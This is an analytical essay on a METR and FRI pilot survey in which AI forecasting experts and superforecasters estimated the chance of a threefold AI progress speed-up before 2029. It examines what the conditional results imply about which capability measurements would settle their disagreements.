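Conditional surveys can show which evidence would change forecasters' minds, and so which capabilities are worth measuring. In a 2025 pilot by METR and FRI, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

METR defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which counts both increases in computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much as the old model's for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress is three times as fast if effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

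| Median chance of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assumption | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long, open-ended research would resolve most of the disagreement about a speed-up. That seems to be true only if AI succeeds. METR doesn't report how likely the two groups thought success was, but suppose both gave it a 20% chance. For the superforecasters' estimates to average 8%, they would have to fall to about 5.5% if AI fails, while the experts' would stay near 20%, widening the gap to more than 14 points. Medians from samples this small may not average exactly this way, but a failure would probably leave the two groups at least as far apart as before.

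The experts' median also hardly moved, which is strange. Taken literally, this means they would learn almost nothing about whether progress will speed up from seeing AI outperform researchers on month-long projects. But with only eight people, this could easily be an accident of whose forecasts fell in the middle.

The pilot was more useful in ruling out a poor trigger. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected it by 2027. An easy way for planners to choose triggers is to ask a panel beforehand how much each possible result would change its estimates.

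METR also asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for each event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress became three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent anything so drastic.

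METR calls these results suggestive at best, since its experts weren't typical of the field and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But FRI's adversarial collaboration found much the same thing. Both sides expected powerful AI but disagreed about how it would affect the world. Better tests of AI's abilities may settle arguments about how fast AI is progressing without bringing the two sides closer on how dangerous it is. METR wants to investigate the cause of that disagreement before running a larger survey. That seems the right order, because more respondents would make each group's median more precise but wouldn't show which group is right.
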